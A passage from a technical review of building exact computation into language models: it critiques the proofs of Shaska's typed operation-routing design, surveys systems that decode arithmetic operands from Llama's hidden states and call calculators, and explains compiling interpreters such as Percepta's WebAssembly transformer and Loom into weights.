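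Finally, Shaska claims that chains of internal operations are easier to analyse than chains of external calls. An engineer can multiply the tables in a linear chain to find its effect on every input before running it. Shaska also argues that the utilities of separate operations add together if the operations write in perpendicular directions and the output layer keeps those directions apart. The router could then evaluate each operation separately.

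The addition example shows why that might not be enough for a chain. If the output layer reads only the language grade, the first two steps change nothing it reads, so each has a utility of zero. The whole gain of 1 comes from the last step, which returns the answer to the language grade. A rule that requires every step to lower the loss would never start the program. The router would have to evaluate all three steps together, and Shaska leaves how to select whole chains as an open problem.

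## What do the proofs behind the typed design establish?

Shaska supports the typed design with proofs instead of experiments. Some of the proofs assume most of what an engineer would need to show, and others fail on small examples. Except where noted, the checks below are not from Shaska's paper, and a reader can repeat them with a calculator.

### Tools that already equal linear blocks

The main theorem turns chains of external tools into chains of block maps. It assumes that every tool, together with its encoder and decoder, already gives exactly the same result as some linear block. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because applying one matrix and then another is the same as applying their product.

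The assumption fails for some very simple tools. XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It is the same as addition modulo 2, so it is the smallest case of Shaska's addition example in which the model reads both numbers from the text. Suppose that separate coordinates hold the two bits, a and b. Any linear map then produces a score of the form s(a) + t(b), with one part from each bit. If the model answers 1 whenever the score is above a threshold θ, XOR requires

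s(0) + t(0) ≤ θ

s(1) + t(1) ≤ θ

s(0) + t(1) > θ

s(1) + t(0) > θ.

Together, the first two lines imply that the sum of all four parts is at most 2θ. The last two imply that the same sum is greater than 2θ, so no linear map can satisfy all four lines.

A linear map also fails with a larger modulus. Suppose it scores each possible answer modulo 5 and the model picks the highest score. To be right for every pair of digits, the model would have to score the right answer above the answer that is one too high, so the right answers would have a larger total score over all 25 pairs. But the two totals are equal, because in both of them each answer is paired once with every first digit and once with every second digit.

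With other encodings, a linear map can be enough if the decoder does the nonlinear part. For example, if the model stores the bits as plain quantities, a linear map can add them to get 0, 1 or 2, and the decoder can complete the XOR by turning both 0 and 2 into 0.

Alternatively, the encoder could reserve one coordinate for every possible pair of inputs. A linear map can compute any function of such a code because its table has a separate column for each pair. XOR needs only four coordinates, but adding two numbers from 0 to 9,999 needs 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸, about 24,000 times as many as a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B contains. The block map would be a list of answers, and the encoder would first have to identify which of the 100 million pairs it had. Adding digit by digit, as on paper, takes only 200 coordinates, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. But after each step, the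 model has to combine the new carry with the next two digits into a single code, and no linear map can do that either.

Shaska has a reply, which is to use nonlinear blocks like those in the design's feed-forward layers. One small block of this kind computes XOR as

max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1).

The theorem still holds for nonlinear blocks, since nonlinear functions can also be chained. But it becomes less informative, because it now amounts to the claim that if the blocks include a copy of every tool, then chains of blocks include a copy of every chain of tools. An engineer can no longer find the effect of a chain by multiplying tables. Shaska also warns that nonlinear blocks may lose the identifiability guarantees, which concern whether an observer can recover the blocks uniquely.

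The theorem also weakens the claim of type safety. In the earlier example with three grades, the permitted list does not include a transition from number to retrieval, but two permitted maps carry content from number to language and then to retrieval. Under the theorem, this chain is itself a block map, so the list would have to include it. Forbidding a transition therefore rules out a direct step between two grades, but information can still pass from one to the other through a third.

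### A router that needs the answer

One of Shaska's own lemmas shows why the model's predictions cannot stand in for the correct next token, which the router needs to calculate utility. If the next token follows a distribution P, the average utility is

D(P ‖ p) − D(P ‖ p⁺),

where p stands for the model's predictions before the operation and p⁺ for its predictions afterwards. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The average is positive when the operation brings the predictions closer to P.

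P is unknown during generation. If the router uses the model's current predictions in its place, the first term is zero and the average utility can never be positive. In the earlier example, an operation raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.9, which gives a utility of 1.50. If there is only one other possible token, its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the utility would be −2.08 if that token were correct. Weighting the two cases by the current predictions, 0.2 and 0.8, gives an average of −1.36, so the router would reject a good operation. Weighting them by the new predictions, 0.9 and 0.1, gives +1.15, but this average can never be negative, so it gives the router no basis for rejecting any operation, even a bad one.

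A deployed router therefore needs another signal. The learned score could provide one because it depends only on the context, but the training procedure does little to improve it. Suppose the problem is 4 + 2 modulo 5 and the router can apply any of five tables, for adding 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, directly to the language grade. The table for adding 2 has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0. With equal learned scores, equal thresholds and the default settings, the router gives the right table 97% of the weight. This choice depends on the answer and does not use the 2 in the question. The training loss goes down, but the router cannot make the same choice when the answer is missing.

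Shaska also proves that the router concentrates on the most useful operation as β grows. The proof assumes that one operation is clearly better than the rest and that the router has access to the utilities, so the proof doesn't cover a model generating new text.

A separate problem is that the equations choose operations for each token, but the pseudocode averages the learned scores and the losses over a whole batch of examples. Every example in the batch then gets the same mixture of operations, even if some contain sums and others contain none.

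### Do separate gains add up?

For a linear output layer, Shaska claims that the utilities of perpendicular operations add exactly and that choosing operations one at a time therefore gives the best result.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to test this. Suppose all three start with a score of 0 and token 1 is correct. One operation adds 1 to the score of token 1 and another adds 1 to the score of token 2, so the two changes are perpendicular.

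| Change | Loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.099 | 0 |
| Add 1 to the score of token 1 | 0.551 | 0.547 |
| Add 1 to the score of token 2 | 1.551 | −0.453 |
| Both | 0.862 | 0.237 |

The separate utilities add up to 0.094, but applying both operations gains 0.237. The softmax causes the difference. It divides by a total over all the tokens, so the effect of raising one score depends on the others. In the proof, the interaction between two changes δ and δ′ appears as

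δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ′,

where diag(p) is a table with the three probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Shaska takes this quantity to be zero for perpendicular changes. Here it is −1/9.

Choosing operations one at a time can also fail. Suppose one operation adds 2, 4 and −½ to the three scores, and another adds 2, −½ and 4. These changes are again perpendicular. Each alone raises the loss by 1.04, but together they lower it by 0.30. A router that evaluated the operations separately would therefore reject both.

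The claim is approximately true for small changes. If the operations in the table added 0.1 instead of 1, the sum of the separate utilities would be within 4% of the joint utility. Shaska's theorem that operations with positive utility lower the loss also assumes a small step. But a block map replaces the entire content of a grade, which changes the scores by 1 in the addition example.

The paper's geometric account of utility has a related problem. An appendix estimates the utility of a small change as ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ. This formula leaves out the correct token, which determines whether a change helps or harms. In the three-token example, it gives 0.111 both for raising token 1, which helps, and for raising token 2, which harms. The main text derives a similar expression with a minus sign, for utility averaged over the model's own predictions. A router following the appendix would therefore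 pick the operation with the largest value of the quadratic expression, while one following the main text would pick the smallest.

### An addition that undoes itself

The paper contains two versions of modular addition. The appendix version, the three-step program described earlier, works. In the main-text version, the map into the number grade shifts the digit forward, and the return map shifts it back by the same amount. For 4 + 2 modulo 5, the first map turns 4 into 1, the correct answer, and the second turns 1 back into 4.

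The operation therefore has no effect on the prediction. After the first map, the output layer still receives the old digit, because its only input is the language grade. After the second map, the language grade contains the old digit again. The utility is zero in both cases, although Shaska's proposition puts it above a positive minimum. According to the proposition, a suitably matched output layer also makes the utility both infinite and equal to the entire earlier loss, which is impossible because that loss is finite.

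The paper's own theory of round trips would predict the cancellation. Shaska models a round trip between grades as an adjoint pair, which in ordinary coordinates means that each map's matrix is the other's with rows and columns swapped. The two shifts form such a pair. According to the theory, a round trip keeps the part of a vector that the pair can represent, and further trips change nothing. This is correct if the map out of the smaller space preserves lengths, as a shift does. A trip that only keeps or discards content cannot perform addition, so that step has to happen between the two maps, as it does in the appendix.

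Without the condition on lengths, the claim about repeated trips is false. For example, if both maps double a single number, they are an adjoint pair, but one round trip multiplies the number by 4 and two multiply it by 16.

### What an observer can recover from the weights

The identifiability lemma is sound, though modest. It proves that the grades and a layer's complete linear map uniquely determine which blocks are nonzero and what their values are. In the addition example, the middle step acts on ten coordinates, five for language and five for numbers. An engineer can divide its ten-by-ten table into four blocks and find A₂, the table for adding 2, in the block that maps the number grade to itself. Comparing all 25 entries of that block with the intended table would determine whether it adds 2 to every valid digit code.

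The lemma does not show that the declared grades are the right ones. If training stored half of the information about a digit in the language grade, the engineer could still divide the table by the declared grades and get a unique set of blocks. The proof also does not depend on the grades' names, so swapping the labels "language" and "number" would leave every equation true. The lemma does not let anyone infer the blocks from the model's answers either, because different coordinates inside the grades can produce the same answers.

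### Four diagnostics and no trained model

Shaska's *Graded Transformers* proves that a transformer with graded coordinates can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The proof relies on the ordinary transformer's ability to do the same and on the scaling being reversible, so it shows that grading does not reduce what the network can represent. The paper also claims that grading saves weights, but this applies to tasks whose answers depend mainly on the coordinates with the highest grades, so the grades have to suit the task. It calls experiments on tasks such as parsing equations "a key next step".

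The November paper proposes experiments using networks of two to four layers and 10,000 to 100,000 synthetic tokens, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, but reports no results. The data and code fields on Shaska's web page for the paper are empty, and no later version or trained implementation seems to have appeared by December 2026.

The proposal includes four diagnostics for a trained model:

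- the distribution of utilities before and after training
- how strongly the router concentrates its weight on a few operations
- how much the loss rises when a researcher disables one transition
- whether higher router scores go with positive utility.

All four diagnostics concern either an operation's usefulness for predicting the next token or the router's choice of that operation. None checks whether the operation matches its name. Suppose a block map labelled "add 2" is correct for 0, 1 and 2 but wrong for 3 and 4. If the test texts never contain a 3 or a 4, the block map can pass every diagnostic, even though running it on a 3 would reveal the error.

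Researchers have trained networks with some related parts. *BRo-JEPA* (2026) describes a network that does modular arithmetic on images of handwritten characters. It encodes an image as a vector and applies the requested operation by rotating blocks of that vector. Rotations suit modular arithmetic because five turns of 72 degrees lead back to the start, just as adding 1 five times does modulo 5. Models that instead represented the operation as an added vector learned the operations in their training data but failed on new ones, so a test using only familiar operations would miss this failure.

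*Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on six-digit arithmetic and had it choose among discrete routing codes. The training loss rewarded information gain, which is also one of Shaska's interpretations of utility. The model was given no labels for steps such as carrying a digit, but its codes came to correspond to steps that earlier work had identified. The codes also affect the answer. On problems with many carries, swapping a single code at one position in the answer corrected between 27% and 31% of the wrong predictions.

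## Can symbols be read from hidden states, computed on and written back?

Shaska's typed design assumes an encoder that puts clean symbols into the hidden space and a decoder that recovers them. Since 2024, several research groups have built such an interface between a working language model and an exact module, such as a calculator. The module makes no arithmetic mistakes, but the combined system can still misread the operands (the numbers in the calculation), choose the wrong operation, or fail to use a correct result.

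Lucky guesses aside, all three steps have to succeed:

P(right answer) = P(operands read correctly) × P(right operation) × P(result used),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 97%, the system answers only 91% of questions correctly, even with a perfect calculator.

### Several symbols in one vector

The published version of Dhanraj and Eliasmith's paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), describes their system's structured vector as a vector symbolic code. This code stores several labelled symbols in one vector and lets software retrieve each of them. Every digit, place value and problem type has its own fixed vector. Adding vectors combines symbols into a set. Binding links a label to its content, so the code can distinguish the 4 in 42 from the 4 in 24.

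Dhanraj and Eliasmith bind vectors by circular convolution:

(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ yᵢ₋ⱼ.

Position numbers start at 0 and wrap around, so in a vector of four numbers, position −1 is the same as position 3. The invented example below encodes the number 42.

| Symbol | Vector |
|---|---|
| Label "tens" | (½, ½, ½, −½) |
| Label "ones" | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Digit 4 | (2, 0, 4, 0) |
| Digit 2 | (4, 0, −2, 0) |

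Binding "tens" to 4 gives (3, −1, 3, 1). The first number is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 0 = 3. To undo the binding, the software convolves the result with the pseudo-inverse of "tens", (½, −½, ½, ½), which keeps the first number of "tens" and reverses the order of the rest. This returns (2, 0, 4, 0), the vector for 4.

Binding "ones" to 2 gives (−2, 0, 4, 0), and adding the two bound pairs gives the code for 42, (1, −1, 7, 1). Unbinding "tens" from this sum gives (3, 3, 5, −3), the vector for 4 plus noise from the other pair. The software then takes the dot product with each digit's vector, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. The dot product is 26 for the digit 4 and 2 for the digit 2, so the tens digit is 4. The margin is smaller for the ones digit, with 26 for the digit 2 and 18 for the digit 4. Dhanraj and Eliasmith use vectors of 2,048 numbers, where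 random vectors are nearly perpendicular and interfere much less.

Their code for "What is 842 mod 910?", which asks for the remainder when 842 is divided by 910, is

n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + type ⊛ modulo.

Binding with a fixed label is a linear map, so a linear encoder can produce this code if the hidden state already holds the digits and the problem type in a form that a linear map can separate. Dhanraj and Eliasmith take the encoder's success as evidence that the hidden state holds them in this form.

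### From a hidden state to an answer

Training the interface takes three stages, starting with the encoder, which learns from problems with known operands. The encoder reads the hidden state at layer 17 because its error was lowest there. In earlier layers, the last token's hidden state does not yet contain enough information about the question.

The decoder then learns to turn codes back into hidden states. The later layers normally receive a description of the problem from layer 17, so a vector that describes the solution can disrupt them. Dhanraj and Eliasmith therefore train the decoder further on the next-token loss, until its vectors lead Llama to the right answer.

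Each test question contains two numbers from 0 to 999. The module has rules for eight types of problem, but not for addition or whole-number division. Questions about products and least common multiples ask only for the last three digits, so that every answer fits in one token. The baselines are Llama alone, Llama with an instruction to reason step by step, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

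| Problem type | With the module | Llama alone | Step by step | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder (modulo) | 98.7% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 51.5% |
| Multiplication | 95.6% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2% | 62.6% | 93.2% | 74.5% |
| Least common multiple | 87.3% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Remainder of a square | 58.9% | 7.0% | 32.7% | 5.5% |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
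| Bitwise XOR | 99.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6% | 4.4% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| Addition (untrained) | 98.2% | 100.0% | 78.8% | 46.5% |
| Whole-number division (untrained) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 72.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that the module solved 15.4 times as many problems as step-by-step reasoning and LoRA. This figure is an average of separate ratios, and a ratio becomes very large when the baseline score is near zero. On XOR, for example, the module's 99.4% against a baseline's 1.1% counts as 90 times as many. Average accuracy across the eight trained types was 90% with the module, 31% with step-by-step reasoning and 21% with LoRA, so the module solved roughly three to four times as many problems.

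The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. The encoder trained for 1,000 passes over its data with labels for every digit and problem type, while LoRA trained for one pass with only the answers as labels. None of the baselines could call an external calculator, which would probably have done very well on questions this simple.

### Reading the operands

At layer 17, the encoder misread 0.49% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.57% of hundreds digits. If these errors were independent, about 4% of problems would contain at least one wrong digit. That could account for nearly all the failures on multiplication, but not for the 41% failure rate on remainders of squares. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that Llama solves such problems in two internal steps, which are hard to redirect by changing one layer. However, their method got 83% of these problems right with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, so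 the task's difficulty is not the whole explanation.

Reading became much less reliable when the questions varied. The master's thesis *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (Dhanraj, 2025) used several phrasings for each problem type and only 1,000 training examples. The linear encoder then misread an average of 0.59 digits per three-digit number, and the system's average accuracy was 53.6%. Replacing the encoder with a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every token reduced the error to 0.032 digits per number and raised average accuracy to 93.1%. The wording and the amount of data changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which hurt the linear encoder more.

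The new encoder worked best at layer 2, where the hidden states are still close to the input text. It also has four layers of its own, so the encoder, rather than Llama, may be separating the numbers from the operation. Its success is good evidence that the system can read the question, but weaker evidence that Llama had already separated them.

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) also reads the problem early, after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's message ends, the Integrated Gated Calculator uses attention to find the tokens that contain the two numbers and the operator. It takes the most likely digit for each position and calculates the result on the same chip as the model. Dietz and Klakow left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained 17 million new ones.

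On a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, the system got 99% of additions, subtractions and multiplications right, and 98% of divisions. Llama got 22% of the multiplications right after ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of added weights. Dietz and Klakow think accuracy on division was slightly lower because the benchmark's numbers came from a different distribution than their training data. They did not test word problems, and their calculator accepts numbers only up to a fixed length.

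The reader also has to match the way Llama divides numbers into tokens. Llama 3.1 splits 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78. The fourth digit from the left always starts the second token, but the place of the fourth digit from the right within its token depends on the number's length. When Dietz and Klakow numbered the digits from the right, the system often did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Picking the most likely digit blocks the gradient, so Dietz and Klakow needed training examples labelled with the correct operands and operator. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, tried to train the reading step with only answers as labels. They attached a simulated computer to the final layer of Llama 3.2 and gave it a library of programs compiled into weights.

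In this computer, every value is a probability distribution. If Llama gives the first number a 90% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 4, adding 2 produces a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 6. Training can therefore pass errors back through the calculation to correct how the numbers are read, as Shaska proposes for block maps.

The 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 learned to use a calculator with 128 possible values perfectly within nine passes over the training data. With a sorting program, it correctly sorted only 37% of 8-letter strings and 33% of 12-letter strings, even though the correct algorithm was already in the library. Saldyt and Kambhampati mainly blame the step that reads letters from the hidden states, because one token can contain several letters and the sorted answer gives only indirect evidence about which letter the model misread. The program also takes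 hundreds of steps, which amplify small numerical errors, so this module is less exact in practice than an ordinary sorting program.

A system can also score well by reading the question's text instead of the hidden states. Rune, a project described in Videla's 2026 draft *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, is designed to rule this out. Its software may not parse the prompt or see the correct operands. It has to recover both numbers and the operation from the activations of an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B before Python calculates anything. Rune reads the numbers at layer 22 because Videla considers reading them at their own positions in early layers "too close to parsing in disguise".

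For whole numbers up to 9,999, Rune solved 86.5% of multiplication problems and 96.9% of least common multiple problems, while Llama on its own solved about 1% and 0.3%. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to identify many problems that Llama could not solve.

Videla also copied the internal states for one problem's operands into a run on a different problem. The decoded numbers and the calculator's answer followed the copied states. This shows that Rune's reader depends on those states, but not that Llama uses them for its own answer. Only division with remainder had enough pairs of problems to meet the standard Videla set in advance.

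The reader recovered none of the operand pairs when Videla tried it on a Qwen model, so each model may need its own reader. Longer numbers may also cause problems. Llama's accuracy on subtraction fell from 97% with 6-digit answers to 7% with 24-digit answers. Probes could still read the three-digit chunks of longer answers, but the directions they used for neighbouring chunks were closer together, with the smallest angle falling from 66 degrees for 12-digit answers to 59 degrees for 14-digit answers.

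### Choosing the operation

A module also needs to detect when it has no suitable operation. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's module acts only if the problem type in the code has a dot product above 0.8 with one of the eight trained types. In their tests, the correct trained type always had the highest dot product. For a question about whole-number division, the closest match was modulo, at 0.57, so the module stayed off. It also stayed off for every question they tried about philosophy, history and other non-mathematical subjects.

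Accuracy on addition nevertheless fell from 100% to 98.2%, which suggests that the module sometimes acted when it should not have. Accuracy on division rose by about two points, which is hard to attribute to the module because it has no rule for division. Both differences may therefore come partly from using different test questions.

When the wording varied, the linear encoder lowered accuracy on addition from 100% to 95.7% and on division from 52.8% to 50.0%. Dhanraj attributes the drops to the module acting on problems it had no rule for. The transformer encoder identified the problem types more accurately and kept addition at 100%.

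*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden states only to choose which operation to apply and when. An ordinary text parser supplies the most recent numbers in the conversation as operands, so this system does not test whether operands can be read from hidden states. The calculator is a small network with ten mathematical functions in place of neurons. A trained decoder combines hidden states from all of Llama's layers and gives each function a probability.

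The decoder learns from correct answers, without being told the operation. Its loss is

L = −Σ R(f) log p(f) / Σ R(f),

where the sums run over functions sampled from the decoder's probabilities, p(f) is the probability of function f, and R(f) is 1 if f gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the numbers 3 and 5 and the answer 8, only addition is correct, so the loss is −log p(addition). It falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as the probability of addition rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For 2 and 2 with the answer 4, multiplication would earn the same reward, but other examples soon separate the two operations.

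The finished system made no errors on 9,000 single calculations, including products of seven-digit numbers. On the same kinds of problem, GPT-4o averaged 39.5% without tools and 99.8% with a code interpreter, using more than 54 tokens per answer on average with the interpreter. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models newer than GPT-4o still did badly on multiplication and division unless they reasoned at length, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

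A separate switch decides, for each token, whether to use Llama's output or the calculator's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the version built on Llama 3 8B did worse than Llama alone, and Dugan and colleagues think this was because the switch sometimes turned the calculator on at the wrong time. The calculator could do only one operation at once, so it could not evaluate an expression such as "3 + 5 + 7 =", and they trained the switch to leave such expressions to Llama. A larger calculator handled three operations in one step with 96.1% accuracy.

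The computer runs every program in Saldyt and Kambhampati's library and weights each output by the probability that Llama assigns to that program. This lets training adjust the choice of program, but if Llama splits its probability between adding and multiplying 3 and 4, the output is a mixture of 7 and 12.

Rune had the strictest test of whether a system leaves its calculator off when it isn't needed. Videla gave it 10,200 prompts that contained numbers or arithmetic but did not require one of its calculations, such as a story in which someone writes "gcd(48, 18) = 6" on a whiteboard. Rune never called the calculator. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 0.03%. However, the prompts came from the project itself, and people trying to fool the system might find others that trigger the calculator when it isn't needed.

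### Using the result

In Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system, a correct result can still lead to a wrong answer, because Llama's remaining layers have to turn the averaged hidden state into the right token.

One of Dhanraj's later results suggests that they don't always succeed. The transformer encoder read more than 99% of the digits in modulo problems correctly, but the system answered only 87% of those problems correctly. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy per digit would get all six digits right in about 94% of problems, so misreading probably doesn't explain the whole gap. This estimate is rough because the reported percentages seem to be based on a few dozen questions at most. Dhanraj suggests that different problems use different circuits inside Llama, and that the system may need to write the solution into several layers.

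OccamLLM avoids this difficulty by putting the calculator's result directly into the output text. But Llama continues from that text, and it sometimes added digits to a correct number. Dugan and colleagues fixed this by inserting two line breaks and a full stop after every result.

In IGC, the calculator's result changes the hidden states of the tokens that follow, and a learned gate for each token controls how much. Dietz and Klakow also tried adding a trained path that bypassed the calculator. Accuracy varied more during training and ended lower than with the calculator alone. They suspect that the network learned to use this path before the calculator's inputs became reliable, and that the path did not work well on new problems.

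Videla originally hoped to write corrected answers into Llama's residual stream and let the model continue as if it had done the calculation. In the places tested, this was no more accurate than correcting the output token, and it disturbed the model's other behaviour more. Rune's reported scores are therefore based on the answers Python returns, whether or not Llama uses them.

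## How can a program be compiled into a transformer's weights?

The systems in the previous section had to find where Llama stores the numbers in a calculation. Compiled weights make this search unnecessary, because the compiler that calculates the weights from a program also assigns each number a location.

### From small programs to a general computer

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it for interpretability research, where it helps to have a network whose algorithm is known in advance.

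Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. A lookup at another position becomes an attention head, and a rule that needs only the values at one position becomes a feed-forward layer. Suppose a program must mark every letter that repeats the letter before it, such as the second b in "abba". Each letter's hidden state has coordinates for the letter, its position, the previous letter and the answer. At position 3, an attention head attends to position 2 and copies its b into the coordinates for the previous letter. A feed-forward layer then calculates max(0, x + y − 1) for each letter of the alphabet, where x is 1 if the current letter matches it and y is 1 if the previous letter does. Their sum over the alphabet is 1 if the two letters are the same and 0 otherwise.

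A network of this kind has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step until some condition is met. ALTA, a compiler by Shaw and colleagues (2025), adds loops to the language and produces a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly.

Giannou and colleagues used repetition differently in 2023. Their looped transformer contains an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The transformer's weights never change, and the program it runs is part of the input. The interpreter's only instruction, SUBLEQ, subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a chosen instruction if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ is enough for any computation, but it is inconvenient to use. To add 3 and 5, a program subtracts 3 from an empty cell, which gives −3, and then subtracts −3 from 5. According to the project page for *Loom*, the 2023 paper describes 13 layers for this instruction,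 and the released code needs 10.

All these transformers contain only a program, unlike the Qwen model with Agrawal's compiled processor. Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that RASP and Tracr also assume a simplified network, without the normalisation that rescales hidden states in most language models.

### A record that only grows

In March 2026 Percepta, an AI company, announced a transformer containing an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which ordinary compilers can translate languages such as C. Tzamos (2026) explains the design in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*

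An ordinary computer overwrites its memory, but a transformer that generates text can only add tokens to the end. Percepta's interpreter therefore writes every change as new tokens and computes the current state from earlier tokens. It keeps intermediate values on a stack, a pile from which a program takes the most recent value first. The program for 3 + 5 has four instructions: put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add the top two values, and output the result. The model receives these instructions as tokens and generates the following trace.

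| Instruction | Value written | Change in stack depth | Depth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 3 on the stack | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| Put 5 on the stack | 5 | +1 | 2 |
| Add the top two values | 8 | −1 | 1 |

The model then outputs 8 and halts. Each value takes four tokens, one for each byte of a 32-bit number, and a fifth token records the change in depth.

The depth, in the last column of the table, does not appear in the trace. The network calculates it as a running sum, using an attention head whose keys are all equal, so the head gives every earlier entry the same weight and returns their average. After three entries, the average of +1, +1 and −1 is ⅓, and multiplying by 3 gives a depth of 1. The network tracks the instruction pointer, the number of the next instruction, in the same way. Just before the addition, the depth is 2, so the network looks up the latest values at depths 2 and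 1 (5 and 3) and adds them.

### Finding one value among millions

For these lookups, an attention head has to select one address and ignore its neighbours. Percepta's design gives address j the key (2j, −j²). To read address i, the head uses the query (i, 1), so the score of each key is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The score is highest when j = i and falls on both sides. For address 3, the query is (3, 1).

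| Address | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 |

If the key contained +j² instead of −j², the scores would be 7, 16, 27, 40 and 55, and the head would always select the last address.

The head must also return only the value with the highest score, which Percepta achieves with hard-max attention. An ordinary softmax over these scores would give address 3 only 56% of the weight and return a mixture of all five values.

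This choice makes the lookup fast. A standard attention head compares its query with every earlier key, so each new token takes more computation than the last. But a key of two numbers is a point in a plane, and the key that best matches the query is the point farthest in the query's direction. That point is always on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the set of keys. Software that maintains this boundary as the trace grows can find the point in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the trace's length. For a million entries, that means roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million.

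The published formula does not explain how the interpreter reads the latest value when a program has written to the same address more than once. Programs often do this, and every write to an address leaves an identical key in the trace. Tzamos's rule for ties is to average the values, so if address 3 held 4 and later 10, the formula by itself would return 7 instead of 10. The interpreter must therefore also favour recent entries in some way, such as by adding a small bonus that grows with time. The total bonus would have to stay below 1 over the entire trace, because the neighbouring addresses score only 1 less than the right one.

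### Compiled or trained?

Percepta's transformer is tiny, with 7 layers, hidden states of 36 numbers and 18 attention heads of two dimensions each. According to the published code, the layers contain 63,504 weights, excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Tzamos reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and runs of several million steps.

The main demonstration is a Sudoku solver, written as a conventional program and executed by the transformer. It solved every puzzle in a set of hard benchmarks, including a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala that took just under three minutes, or about 5.4 million tokens at 30,000 tokens per second. This shows that the network can execute a program over millions of tokens without a fatal mistake. It is little evidence of whether transformers can learn Sudoku, since the programmer supplied the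 solving method.

The weights were compiled, although the announcement was ambiguous about this. One passage says the model "learns an interpreter", while the next sentence mentions compilation machinery for generating the weights, so the comparison table on the *Loom* page lists them as "constructed or trained, unspecified". Percepta resolved the ambiguity later that month by releasing code with the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". Sah names the method as mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy a list of constraints.

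In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, @austegard.com recounts how a software architect and an AI agent rebuilt the design in a day and a half, before they had any of Percepta's code. Their version had 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights, and used 5 of its 18 attention heads. They ran it on programs with loops and branches, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, and every trace matched a conventional interpreter's token for token. With 50,000 entries, looking one up was 35 times faster than scanning them all. This is good evidence that the published design works, though it does not confirm Percepta's own speed or the Sudoku results. The project later grew to 55 instructions, and a dedicated Mojo program executed 1.2 million steps in 17 milliseconds, as oaustegard reports in *llm-as-computer*.

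The same pair had first tried to train the interpreter because they misread Percepta's approach. Their network learned to fetch both operands from the stack but had trouble adding them. Trained on a curriculum of gradually harder material, it produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. They attribute the difficulty to gradient descent, since the compiled version of the same architecture worked immediately.

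A transformer can also learn to execute programs through training. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on random programs in a simplified language called MicroPy. It then executed human-written programs, including binary addition and multiplication. But the evidence that a trained interpreter works comes only from the programs it has been tested on, whereas the weights of a compiled one can be derived and checked line by line.

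Compiled systems also differ in how much of the work happens inside the network. *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, a separate project, uses the same kind of keys, but an ordinary program analyses the code first. According to the project, this program works out where each local variable's value will come from and how the memory addresses map, then passes the results to the network as position information. The network still does the calculations, but it doesn't have to find all its own inputs.

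### A computer with a fixed memory

Mehmet Kerem Turkcan of Columbia University returned to the looped design for *Loom*, which runs programs written in a subset of C. Loom keeps everything in a table of 1,024 columns, each with 155 numbers, instead of writing a trace. In the standard version, 32 columns are for temporary work, 64 are memory cells and 928 hold instructions. The table stores bits as −1 and +1.

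One pass through eight layers executes one instruction. The first layer fetches the instruction, the next two fetch its operands, and the fourth does the arithmetic. The fifth writes the result to memory, the sixth and seventh determine which instruction comes next, and the eighth cleans up rounding errors. The software then feeds the table back into the first layer.

Loom has 22 instructions, but its fourth layer can only subtract. The other operations work by preparing suitable operands. To add 3 to 5, the second layer turns 3 into −3 and the fourth subtracts it from 5. The subtraction relies on a simple fact about feed-forward layers, which is that

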